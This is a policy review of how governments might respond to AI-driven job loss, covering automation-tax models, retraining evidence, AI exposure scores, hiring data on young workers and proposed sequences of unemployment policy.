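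The dockers' agreement slowed the loss of jobs without slowing mechanization. The dockers had advantages that Armour's workers lacked, since cargo was growing and the ports stayed open. A firm can let retirement shrink its workforce only if it still has work for everyone else. The two cases differ in many ways, so they can't show that job guarantees work better than retraining.

### The retraining law of 1962

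*Back to the Surplus* (2022), citing the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, describes the federal government's position as helping people who had lost their jobs to technology without restricting the technology or questioning its value.

Congress put this into practice with the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962. Unemployment had reached about 7% the year before, and many politicians blamed automation. The law paid for courses and up to a year of living allowances, mainly for experienced workers who had families and whose skills had become obsolete.

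Then the economy recovered, and employers rehired many of those workers without retraining. Congress opened more places to young people in 1963, and by 1966 the Labor Department was aiming about two-thirds of the programme at poor and poorly educated people. The law therefore provides little evidence on how retraining works for people displaced by machines.

The best-known evaluation, Orley Ashenfelter's *Estimating the Effect of Training Programs on Earnings* (1978), followed people who trained in 1964. Men earned $150 to $500 more a year just after the course, but perhaps half of that gain disappeared within five years. Women gained $300 to $600 a year, which did not fade. The study had no random assignment, and Ashenfelter had to adjust for a drop in trainees' earnings just before they enrolled, so the estimates are less reliable than those from a randomized trial.

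### How many job losses can retirement absorb?

Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people and will need only 500. Each year 2% of its workers retire and 2.7% move to other work. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) uses these rates for American workers in routine jobs. If employers cut jobs at a steady pace and hire only when they run short of staff, how many people they have to lay off depends heavily on how long the change takes.

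| Time taken to cut 500 jobs | People laid off |
|---|---|
| 2 years | About 430 |
| 5 years | About 325 |
| 10 years | About 150 |
| 20 years | Almost none |

The same number of jobs disappears in every row. In the slowest case, the harm falls mainly on young people who would have entered the occupation and now have to find other work. They can usually do that more easily, as did the young women who became secretaries instead of operators. When the change takes two years, the harm falls mostly on people in mid-career, who have skills to lose and decades left to work.

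The example assumes that people keep leaving at the same rate. In a recession fewer workers would find other jobs, so a ten-year change could still cause more than 150 layoffs. Older workers may also stay on for a redundancy payment, as many did at the Australian car plants.

A slow transition is not always gentle, however. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) uses data on American men to compare the occupations that gained most from new manufacturing technology after 1900 with those that gained most from computers and communications after 1980.

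| | Manufacturing technology, from 1900 | Computers and communications, from 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative employment in the favoured occupations | Rose soon after 1900 | Rose only after 2000 |
| Relative wages there | Changed little | Rose quickly from 1980 to 2000 |
| Who moved in | Older and younger workers alike | Younger workers only |
| Tasks compared with other jobs | Fairly similar | Much less similar |

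The computer transition was slow because older workers could not easily do the new jobs. Wages rose in these occupations, but employment in them grew only as a new generation trained for the work. In a model of the transition, making it much easier for existing workers to switch reduces the welfare loss from the slow transition by a third.

Whether slower change protects workers depends on which part of the change is slow. If jobs disappear slowly, workers have time to retire or leave. If new jobs fill slowly because few people can do them, workers may gain little for years, and training could help them more than delay would. The historical comparison is weaker evidence than the study of operators because it covers only two episodes and uses a model to explain the difference between them.

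### The case for a temporary tax on technology

Lehr and Restrepo ask whether a government should slow automation. They divide the economy into "islands", each a type of job or part of an industry. All workers start with the same wage. A new technology can then replace labour on some islands, and it gets cheaper over time. Workers leave those islands at a fixed rate α, so after t years a share e^(−αt) remains. At α = 2.7% a year, 76% are still there after ten years, ignoring retirement.

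No employer on a disrupted island pays a worker more than the technology costs. If a machine can do a year's work for $30,000, the wage falls to that amount. A 10% tax on the machine raises the wage to $33,000, and the government returns the revenue to all households equally.

The tax helps the people still on the island but makes production less efficient. At the best rate, those two effects balance:

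*τ = the sum, over all groups of workers, of (W ÷ m) × g × e*

Here τ is the tax rate, W is a group's total wages, m is total spending on the technology, g is how much more an extra dollar is worth to that group than to the average household, and e is the percentage fall in the group's wage when use of the technology rises by 1%. Suppose disrupted workers' total wages are twice the spending on the technology, an extra dollar is worth 20% more to them than to the average household, and e is 0.2. Their part of the sum is then 2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or a tax of 8%. The tax falls to zero in the long run because eventually no workers are left on the island to benefit.

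Lehr and Restrepo fitted the model to the fall in wages for routine American jobs, such as clerical and production work, after 1985. Without a tax, automation leaves the workers it disrupts 1% to 3% worse off over their lives and everyone else about 8% better off. The best tax on automation is 7.5% to 10% in the first decade, and it falls to 1% by 2020 in the version that phases it out fastest. This tax makes the disrupted workers 2 to 4 percentage points better off and reduces everyone else's gain by 1 to 2 points.

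This result depends on the government being unable to identify the people automation has hurt. If it could pay them directly, the best tax on automation would be zero. A more generous safety net doesn't solve the problem in the model, because most of the money goes to people automation hasn't affected, and the higher taxes discourage work. Slowing automation therefore does better than broad income support but worse than well-targeted aid.

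### Workers who can't borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue for a similar tax even if the government cares only about efficiency. In their model, displaced workers wait for a chance to change occupation, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and are less productive in the new job. Their income drops and later partly recovers, but they can't borrow as much as they would like in the meantime.

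A firm automates until the last bit of automation just breaks even:

*The sum, over all years t, of Δ(t) ÷ (1 + r)^t = 0*

Δ(t) is the change in output in year t from automating slightly more, and r is the market interest rate. The change is negative at first because automation costs money and displaced workers need time to become productive elsewhere. It becomes positive later.

Firms may discount future income at a lower rate than displaced workers do. Suppose automating one more task lowers income by $100 now and raises it by $130 in five years. At 4% interest, the later gain is worth $107 today, so the firm automates the task. A displaced worker who is short of cash may discount the future at 10%, which makes the gain worth only $81. The firm has no reason to take the worker's rate into account, so it automates too early.

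| | Lehr and Restrepo | Beraja and Zorzi |
|---|---|---|
| Why slow automation | Aid can't be limited to the losers | Displaced workers can't borrow enough |
| Best tax | 7.5–10% in the first decade, then falling | About 5%, rising to 7% over a decade, then near zero by year 25 |
| Gain to workers whose jobs are automated | 2–4 points | 0.8% |
| Cost to other current workers | 1–2 points | 0.19% |

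Beraja and Zorzi estimate that with the tax, the change takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16, and future generations lose 0.08%. Giving affected workers the same benefit through wage supplements would cost the government about $20,000 per worker. Hyman estimates that TAA spent more than twice that on a typical participant, but automation affects so many people that the total cost of the supplements would far exceed TAA's budget.

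The similar tax rates are weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because both teams fitted their models to the same study of routine workers' wages. Beraja and Zorzi point out that language-processing AI tends to affect better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily. Their argument for slowing automation is weaker for those workers.

### Is a delay better than a warning?

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the best policy for workers who can save blocks automation almost completely for about five years, then lets it in gradually. Lehr and Restrepo describe this as equivalent to announcing the technology and promising to introduce it from the sixth year. Workers keep earning their old wage while they save and look for other work.

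Erhan Artuç, Shubham Chaudhuri and John McLaren reach a related result for trade in *Delay and Dynamics in Labor Market Adjustment* (2008). They simulated an economy in which changing industry is hard, and how hard it is varies between workers and over time. When the government announces a tariff cut in advance, some workers leave the affected industry before the cut takes effect and wages rise for those who stay, much as Hakobyan and McLaren found in places awaiting NAFTA's tariff cuts. The announcement therefore narrows the gap between winners and losers.

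Such an announcement works only if people believe it and can act on it. Colombia planned to open its economy gradually in 1990 but cut tariffs within two years, partly because officials feared that political opposition would stop a slower reform. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the country should have kept about a quarter of its original tariffs until 2000, in addition to those it kept permanently. The rapid cut would have been right only if about 20% of affected workers could change jobs each year, and Lehr and Restrepo estimate that 3% could. But their calculation assumes that the government would have kept its promise to finish the reform.

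### When the queue for retraining gets too long

Pace also affects how well help works. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models two AI transitions that eliminate the same number of jobs but at different speeds. In both, displaced workers must pass through a retraining system with limited room. The number who finish each year is

*M = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))*

Z is the system's capacity, U is the number of people in it and ρ is the rate at which they would finish without crowding. If Z is 100 people a year and ρ = 1, about 39 of 50 people finish in a year, but only 95 of 300 do. Some of those still waiting leave the labour force for good, through early retirement or disability benefits.

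AI adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level in the slower transition and 4.4 years in the faster one. At the peak of the faster transition, nearly 9% of the workforce loses a job each year, over three times the system's capacity. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force permanently is 8% in the slower transition and 26% in the faster one. The faster transition would be worthwhile only if AI raised labour productivity by at least 7.2%, or by 12% if the extra free time of people who stop working is given no value.

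Expanding the system could substitute for some of the delay. With the largest capacity that Levy Yeyati considers, the 7.2% threshold falls to 3.4%. This supports hiring teachers and advisers before layoffs begin, even if nobody yet knows which workers will need them. TAA ran short of training places when community colleges filled up during the 2009 recession.

The model probably overstates the bottleneck, because many displaced workers find jobs without taking a course. It also assumes that adoption is gradual. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), steady improvements in AI can suddenly make firms that employ only people unable to compete, and all of them close. If that happened, slowing AI's progress would delay the layoffs but might not spread them out.

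### What slowing change would cost

The models support a modest tax, which differs from slowing the technology itself. A 7% tax mainly stops firms from using machines that would save less than 7%. Slower development also deprives the economy of machines that would have saved 30%, and it raises no revenue. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that halving the speed of progress in automating routine jobs would have lowered welfare by 0.42%, even with no tax or other new help for workers.

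Governments would also have to decide what to tax. Nevada taxes transport companies that use driverless vehicles, and South Korea reduced its tax credit for automation. Those technologies are easy to identify, but the same AI program can replace one worker and help another. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) suggests that firms' purchasing records may make automation easier to measure. A simpler first step would be to remove tax breaks that favour machines over workers. Beraja and Zorzi note that the United States seems to have such tax breaks.

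Firms could avoid a national tax by moving abroad, which neither tax model accounts for. A supermarket has to stay near its customers, but a call centre or car plant competes with untaxed rivals abroad. If the work moves, employees lose their jobs anyway and the country also loses the output. This objection is strongest for goods and services that are easiest to trade, and it matters for current proposals to manage the pace of AI adoption.

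Subsidies that keep people in their old jobs avoid that problem but can support firms that have no future, as German coal subsidies did for decades. The best evidence comes from short-time work. In *When Short-Time Work Works* (2018), Pierre Cahuc, Francis Kramarz and Sandra Nevoux found that the French scheme saved jobs during the 2008–09 recession at firms whose revenue had fallen sharply. At other firms, it reduced hours without saving jobs.

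Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found in *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (2023) that Italy's scheme kept many more people employed while the subsidy lasted, but less productive firms were more likely to use it. When the downturn persisted, workers gained little long-term protection, and the scheme made it harder for more productive firms to grow. Both studies support causal claims about recessions, but not about automation.

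The Italian result is more relevant to automation, because a job that a machine has taken over is unlikely to return when demand recovers. Short-time work could still give people paid time to search or retrain if the subsidy had an end date and workers knew their old jobs would end with it.

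## Can workers be identified before AI displaces them?

Paid time to search or retrain helps most when it goes to people whose jobs are about to end, but nobody can yet identify the workers AI is about to displace. Researchers can rank occupations by how much of their work AI could do, and young people's employment has weakened in the occupations near the top. But the rankings have not predicted which existing workers would lose their jobs. Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, and AI's effects are hard to separate from those of high interest rates and firms reversing their pandemic hiring, which happened as AI spread.

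### From tasks to a score

Exposure measures how much a technology could affect a job's tasks, but it does not predict that the job will disappear. Most AI exposure scores start from O*NET, a database of the tasks in about 800 American occupations. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated each task 1 if a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least double the speed of the task. They rated it 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do this, and 0 otherwise.

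Newer scores add records of what people actually use AI for. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, counted a task only if Claude's users did enough of it at work. Roughly, their measure is:

*Observed exposure = the sum, over all tasks, of (share of working time) × (1 if AI does the task, 0.5 if AI assists a person, 0 if there is little or no use)*

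An invented bookkeeping job shows how the two kinds of score differ.

| Task | Share of time | Theoretical rating | Use of AI | Adds to observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | 40% | 1 | AI does it | 40 points |
| Drafting reports | 30% | 1 | AI assists | 15 points |
| Reconciling accounts in special software | 20% | 0.5 | None seen | 0 |
| Counting stock in the warehouse | 10% | 0 | None seen | 0 |

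The job's theoretical exposure is 80% and its observed exposure is 55%. The gap can be much wider in real occupations. AI could in theory speed up 94% of the work in computing and mathematical occupations, but their observed exposure was only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had an observed exposure of zero. The theoretical ratings date from early 2023, so they probably understate what current models can do.

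Usage records are flawed too, because Claude's users are not representative of the workforce. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) report that computing and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of American jobs but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of those by business customers. A job can therefore look safe because the people in it rarely use Claude. When Yin and Ogut ranked occupations by platform usage to allocate a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund, 39% of the money went to occupations that did not count as exposed once the data were reweighted to match the workforce.

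### Why a high score can mean different things

Suppose 100 analysts write 1,000 reports a year, and AI halves the time each report takes. If cheaper reports double sales, the firm still needs 100 analysts. If sales rise by only 20%, it needs 60. With a fifth of its analysts leaving each year, the firm could get down to 60 in a little over two years by hiring nobody. It would need layoffs only if it wanted to shrink faster or if fewer people left. The analysts' exposure score is the same whether the firm keeps them all, shrinks by not hiring, or lays people off.

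A worker's risk also depends on how exposure is spread across the tasks in a job. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, find that employers want less labour for jobs with higher average exposure, but that the drop is smaller when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. A worker who hands two of five tasks to AI can spend more time on the other three, but if AI does part of all five, the worker has no obvious task to spend the saved time on.

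An OECD review cited in *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025) reports estimates that between 18.5% and 68% of jobs are exposed to AI. Goldman Sachs put the US share at 70%, but estimated that AI was likely to replace workers in only about 7% of jobs and to complement them in the other 63%. On those figures, about one exposed worker in ten is at high risk. That is far below the share needed for early retraining of all exposed workers to break even, which was about half in the earlier example.

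### What the scores have predicted so far

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks employment through June 2026 at firms with a combined 3.5 to 5 million employees and divides occupations into five groups by theoretical exposure to AI. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. The gap was 15% a year earlier.

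Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%. Exposed young workers did not leave their jobs more often. Separation rates fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations, and the difference came from hiring. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite another study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

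It is less clear how much of the gap AI caused, because exposed jobs tend to need a degree and the market for graduates may have weakened for other reasons. The table compares employment growth in the most and least exposed groups at firms that ADP had covered since 2018.

| Age | Difference in growth, unadjusted | Adjusted for the share of graduates in the occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 points | −9.1 points (barely significant) |
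| 26–30 | −4.8 points (not significant) | −4.5 points (not significant) |
| 35–40 | +0.1 points (not significant) | +1.3 points (not significant) |
| 50 and over | −0.9 points (not significant) | −2.9 points (not significant) |

The adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. But the two groups of occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. Still, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computing jobs. It is also larger where people use AI to do tasks outright than where AI assists them, as one would expect if AI were replacing junior staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, which seems right, because AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap but the data don't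 show how much.

Even if AI caused all of it, the exposure score would be a poor predictor of employment changes in individual occupations. Young people's employment rose in about 30% of occupations in the most exposed group and did not rise in about 40% of those in the least exposed group.

Anthropic's study found no clear effect of AI on unemployment. Since late 2022, the unemployment rate among the most exposed quarter of workers has moved much like the rate among workers with no exposure. The test could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point, or roughly 400,000 people in a quarter of the American workforce, so it could have missed a smaller rise. The study did find that 22-to-25-year-olds became about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, but this result is only just statistically significant. It also cites Gimbel and colleagues (2025), who found no unusual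 change in the mix of American jobs.

Other results depend on whose AI use the score measures. Yin and Ogut rebuilt Anthropic's measure with ten sets of usage data and kept everything else the same. The estimated link with employment after 2022 varied by a factor of 1.9, and it changed sign when they switched from Claude's consumers to its business customers. When they reweighted to match the workforce, the link for Anthropic's measure shrank by 93% and was indistinguishable from zero, while the link for Microsoft's Copilot shrank by 42% and remained significant. This criticism doesn't apply to the main ADP result, which uses the theoretical ratings, but it weakens the comparison between jobs where AI replaces people and jobs where it assists them.

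In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study by the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) used Claude data on 321 occupations. They found no effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed jobs after 2023, mostly among low earners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with changes in employment rather than base pay. If AI slows wage growth rather than eliminating jobs, help that starts only after a job loss will miss the affected workers.

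The newest reports are consistent with the payroll data but do not settle the cause. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) describes September data showing that some graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as hard as one in a major recession. Yet *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes McCrory as writing in July that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". These findings can both be true because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample.

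### People whom firms never hired

In November 2026 two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its 2005–19 trend had continued. They concluded that the gap came from firms not hiring workers, rather than laying them off (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers name AI as one possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

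The estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs depends heavily on the assumed trend. Actual employment is about 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million if the earlier trend had continued. If employment growth after 2019 would have been about two-thirds of a percentage point a year below that trend even without AI, there would be no missing jobs. Job postings provide a little more specific evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed.

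A firm that shrinks by not replacing people who leave files no layoff notice. In the example above, nobody can identify the 40 analysts the firm would have hired, and they may not know they missed out on a job. Someone looking for a first job usually can't claim unemployment benefits and has no previous wage on which to base wage insurance. Unemployment statistics can also miss these people, because they have no previous occupation on record and may return to college instead of looking for work. Part of the China shock's effect also came through young people who never entered manufacturing.

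Missing out on a job does less harm if another is available. When telephone companies stopped hiring operators, young women became secretaries instead. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed jobs offset about two-thirds of the jobs that young people lost in exposed ones, and their total employment ended up 1.9% lower. Those figures don't show whether the same people moved from exposed jobs to less exposed ones, or whether a would-be programmer now working in a shop earns close to what programming would have paid.

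Young people trying to enter exposed fields have not been laid off, so help would have to be targeted by age, qualification or field of study. Most of them still find work, so this would again create deadweight, meaning help for people who would have found work without it.

### Who could move to other work?

The best evidence on retraining comes from programs funded under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the main federal job-training law. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues analysed 1.9 million training spells between 2012 and 2024, matching trainees to similar people who had asked for help but received only job-search assistance.

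Training raised earnings for people from highly exposed occupations by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by $3,000 in 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to people moving into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part to courses that taught skills useful alongside AI.

This is encouraging, but the comparison is weaker than the one in the TAA study. Workers were not randomly assigned to training, so trainees' motivation may explain part of the gain. Employers were also unusually short of staff in 2022, so changing occupation was easier than it would be if AI were displacing many people at once. WIOA programmes help people who seek out public employment services, so the results may not apply to laid-off software engineers.

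A second study of the same programmes, Google DeepMind's *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), is more pessimistic. It covers more than 23 million participation records from 2017 to 2023. Participants rarely moved into work less exposed to automation, and many returned to their old field. Wages recovered for some, but possibly only because people tend to enrol when their pay is unusually low.

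The two findings conflict less than they seem. The second study covers everyone in the programmes and measures how routine the work is, which is a better guide to older kinds of automation than to AI. Hyman and colleagues look only at occupational training and compare it with job-search help, which should remove from their estimate much of the recovery in pay that would have happened anyway. Workers who move to less exposed work could therefore gain a good deal in pay, even if few manage to move.

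Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre have tried to measure which workers could cope with losing a job exposed to AI. Of about 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed occupations, roughly 26.5 million have an above-median capacity to adapt, according to a summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university. These workers tend to have more education, higher pay and wider professional networks. The remaining 10.6 million or so have a below-median capacity, and they are a more sensible first target for help than everyone in the most exposed occupations.

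However, the measure is relative, so being more adaptable than the typical worker helps less if thousands of equally adaptable people apply for the same vacancies. The summary also counts youth as an advantage, even though young people are the ones whose employment has fallen behind in exposed jobs.

### Can training aim at jobs that will last?

Past attempts to forecast which jobs will disappear should make training agencies cautious. A well-known estimate, cited in Anthropic's study, was that a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to moving abroad. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had grown healthily. The federal government's occupational forecasts have usually got the direction right but have been little better than extending past trends.

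AI exposure is harder to forecast because the scores change. When Yin and Ogut replaced the earliest Claude consumer data with the latest, the estimated employment loss from higher exposure rose from 0.12 to 0.22 percentage points. By the time someone who starts a two-year course today looks for work, AI will be much stronger than it was when the scores were calculated.

Training agencies may not need to predict which occupations will last for decades. In the WIOA data, people gained mainly by moving to work that was less exposed to AI than their old job. Agencies could favour such moves where employers are hiring now, and avoid long courses for junior roles that AI can already do. A high AI-exposure score alone shouldn't rule out a course, because Hyman and colleagues also find many occupations where training for more exposed work pays off.

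Getting into the growing jobs is often the bigger problem. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that 6 to 16 million workers in declining occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Much of the growth is in health care, construction and management, and about 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. These are projections from a model, but credentials are already an obstacle today. A laid-off clerk may know that nursing has good prospects but be unable to spend years qualifying.

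AI may also remove jobs that lead to better ones. Heck, Muro and colleagues (2026), in *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs*, count over 15 million workers without a four-year degree in jobs highly exposed to AI. Nearly 11 million of them are in occupations that have traditionally led to higher-paid work. A course that places someone in one of these jobs could look successful after a year even if the worker has no way to move up.

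### What employers report

Several states want employers to say when AI is behind a layoff. Since March 2025, New York has asked firms that file a layoff notice whether "technological innovation or automation" was a reason. In the first few months, no employer said yes. Some may have had other reasons for the cuts, and others may have feared bad publicity. Employers could also overstate AI's role, because a company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient.

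Even if employers answered honestly, their answers would cover few layoffs, because only a small fraction of layoffs come with a WARN notice. Employers also file these notices after they have decided on the cuts, and the notices don't cover hiring freezes.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would go further. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter, along with positions left unfilled because of AI. Asking about unfilled positions is right, but employers may find it hard to answer, because a manager who doesn't replace a junior analyst may be thinking of AI, the budget and weak orders all at once.

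In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, published by the company, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that junior positions make up a smaller share of its technical hiring than before. By August 2026, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and independence than on technical knowledge. The study covers one company, which sells AI and uses it more than almost any other, and a smaller junior share need not mean fewer junior hires. Still, it suggests that changes in whom firms recruit can appear before any layoffs.

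Anthropic (2026) has also called for rules requiring AI developers and other firms to report how they use AI and how it affects their workforce, and for a small government unit to watch for early signs of trouble. Counts of hires and departures by age and occupation would be more useful than employers' opinions about what caused them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the main federal surveys either don't collect this detail or are too small to give reliable figures. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) now uses the ADP records to publish a monthly dashboard of changes by age and exposure.

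A college could learn from such a series within months that employers had stopped hiring junior programmers, early enough to change next year's courses. The series is less useful to an employment office deciding which employed programmers to call, which still depends on the employer for that information.

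## In what order should policies for AI-driven job loss come?

Governments should start with payment systems that work, better data on hiring and longer notice of layoffs, because these take time to set up and are useful whatever causes the job losses. If an employment office can't tell which programmers will lose their jobs, it can't offer those people help before a layoff. Help before layoff makes sense once it is clear that most jobs in a particular group will go, but most long retraining should wait until after the layoff. Automatic triggers can release money without a new vote in Congress, but those that wait for high unemployment tend to release it late.

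No study has tested a whole sequence of policies, so this order is a judgement that combines separate findings. Some of those findings are causal, and others are only case comparisons. Parts of the order change with the speed of job loss.

### Act early, strengthen insurance, or pass laws that take effect later

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement warning of an economic change larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release, *We Must Act Now* (2026), the economist Anton Korinek argues that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years. He concludes that waiting for certainty would mean acting too late. Korinek helped organise the statement and is on leave at Anthropic.

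MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) calls for research and for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people. It proposes no specific laws, as HCAMag's *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies* points out, so it gives a reason to start early but not an order for introducing policies.

Leibenluft argues that help for workers should start when the risk of displacement becomes high, before anyone is laid off. Workers in listed high-risk occupations or industries would qualify automatically once they lost their jobs, with no investigation of the cause. Some could get help to change careers before a layoff, and the law would require officials to approve assistance within a set number of days after a layoff. Leibenluft accepts that some of this help would go to people who lost their jobs for other reasons, since helping them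 is worthwhile too.

Automatic eligibility after job loss would avoid TAA's slow certification, although certification accounted for only about five of the 32 weeks that trainees waited. A broad list of eligible occupations does little harm at that stage, because everyone who claims has already lost a job. But using the same list before layoffs would create far more deadweight, because most people in exposed occupations may never lose their jobs.

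Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab opposes aid designed specifically for AI-driven job loss in *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* (The Argument). A decade ago, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists, but radiology jobs have since become more popular than ever. A subsidy for radiologists would have gone to a group that didn't need it. Gimbel would instead repair unemployment insurance, which can help whoever loses their job. In Senate testimony, the economist Palagashvili also urged caution, noting that hiring in many exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT came out.

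Evermore (2026), in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*, reaches a similar conclusion for the National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for workers' rights. Evermore mainly worries that new emergency programmes will fail if states have to run them on a weak insurance system. Evermore also doubts that mass retraining is the answer and thinks most unemployed people need help applying their existing skills to other work. This is too sceptical of training, given the gains that Hyman found among TAA participants. The doubt is more justified for courses chosen years before anyone knows which jobs will remain. The Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* takes a middle position, favouring stronger insurance and several kinds of training over one large programme.

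These critics want governments to repair general insurance now and hold back only the AI-specific aid, so they are closer to Leibenluft than they first appear. Leibenluft also wants better support for everyone who loses a job, with AI aid as a supplement, because it would be perverse to treat a well-paid worker displaced by AI more generously than a low-paid worker laid off for another reason.

There is still disagreement about whether people displaced by AI will need help that other unemployed people don't. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* argues that they will, because unemployment insurance supports people through a temporary gap between similar jobs and doesn't help much if the whole occupation has shrunk.

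Another option is to pass the law now but have it take effect only if employment falls. In January 2008 the economist Martin Feldstein suggested that Congress pass a stimulus package immediately but release the money only if private employment fell below its level three months earlier. CBPP (2008), a Washington think tank, thought the idea worth considering. Congress would settle the design before a crisis and spend nothing if none came.

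### Anthropic's plan for three levels of unemployment

Anthropic proposed an order of this kind in June 2026. Its plan is a useful example because it ties most measures to a level of unemployment. The company sells AI, so it has an interest in rules that leave its products alone until the damage is severe, although it says it is ready to pay its "fair share".

| Unemployment | What Anthropic would do |
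|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, easier entry to licensed occupations, tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles, training grants linked to employers, better job matching |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits with an automatic trigger, help for hard-hit industries, monthly payments to people who have run out of benefits or can't find a first job, rules to manage the pace of displacement |
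| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, new taxes, more public spending on jobs such as care and teaching, and possibly a universal basic income or a public fund that owns shares in AI companies |

Before any of this, Anthropic wants modern systems for paying benefits, along with better data and its proposed monitoring unit.

The investment accounts come first because they need time to grow. The federal government already puts money into accounts for newborns. Anthropic would extend them to young adults and to workers in exposed occupations, who could spend the money on retraining or moving. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $1,630 in ten years but only about $1,100 in two. If job losses come quickly, the accounts will hold little more than the government paid in, and Anthropic acknowledges that they would not cushion job losses in the near term.

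Anthropic would support regulations and incentives to slow displacement when unemployment reaches around 10%. It wants them to cover the whole field because a company that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. This is late in the process, since a rise from 5% to 10% in an American labour force of about 170 million means 8.5 million more people out of work. In the models of gradual change, the best tax on automation is highest in the early years, while many workers are still in threatened jobs that the tax can protect.

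Anthropic has reason to be cautious, since slowing useful technology delays its benefits and 5% unemployment is little evidence that workers can't adapt. But even a government that accepted the 10% threshold would need legal powers, definitions and company data long before unemployment reached it. Anthropic also lists a trigger for longer benefits among its measures for 10% unemployment, but the trigger would save little time unless Congress had enacted it beforehand.

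Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), an earlier list of ideas, included a version of TAA for automation. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning outlined this version and suggested starting at about $700 million a year and adjusting the budget to the pace of displacement. Hyman estimated that TAA cost roughly $25,000 per participant a year, so $700 million would support about 28,000 people at a time. A rise of one percentage point in the unemployment rate adds about 1.7 million unemployed people.

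### What lawmakers and labour groups propose

The main proposal in Congress for strengthening general unemployment insurance is the *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet with a House companion. It would extend benefits in any state where unemployment averaged at least 5.5% over three months. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (July 2026) lists it among the bills introduced in this Congress.

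Evermore supports the bill but would also rebuild the Employment Service, a public job-matching agency that dates from 1933 and has lost much of its funding. A worker could then talk to a government adviser the day after a layoff, one who knew which local employers were hiring and could spot fake job ads. The proposal fits with trials in which early job-search help modestly shortened unemployment.

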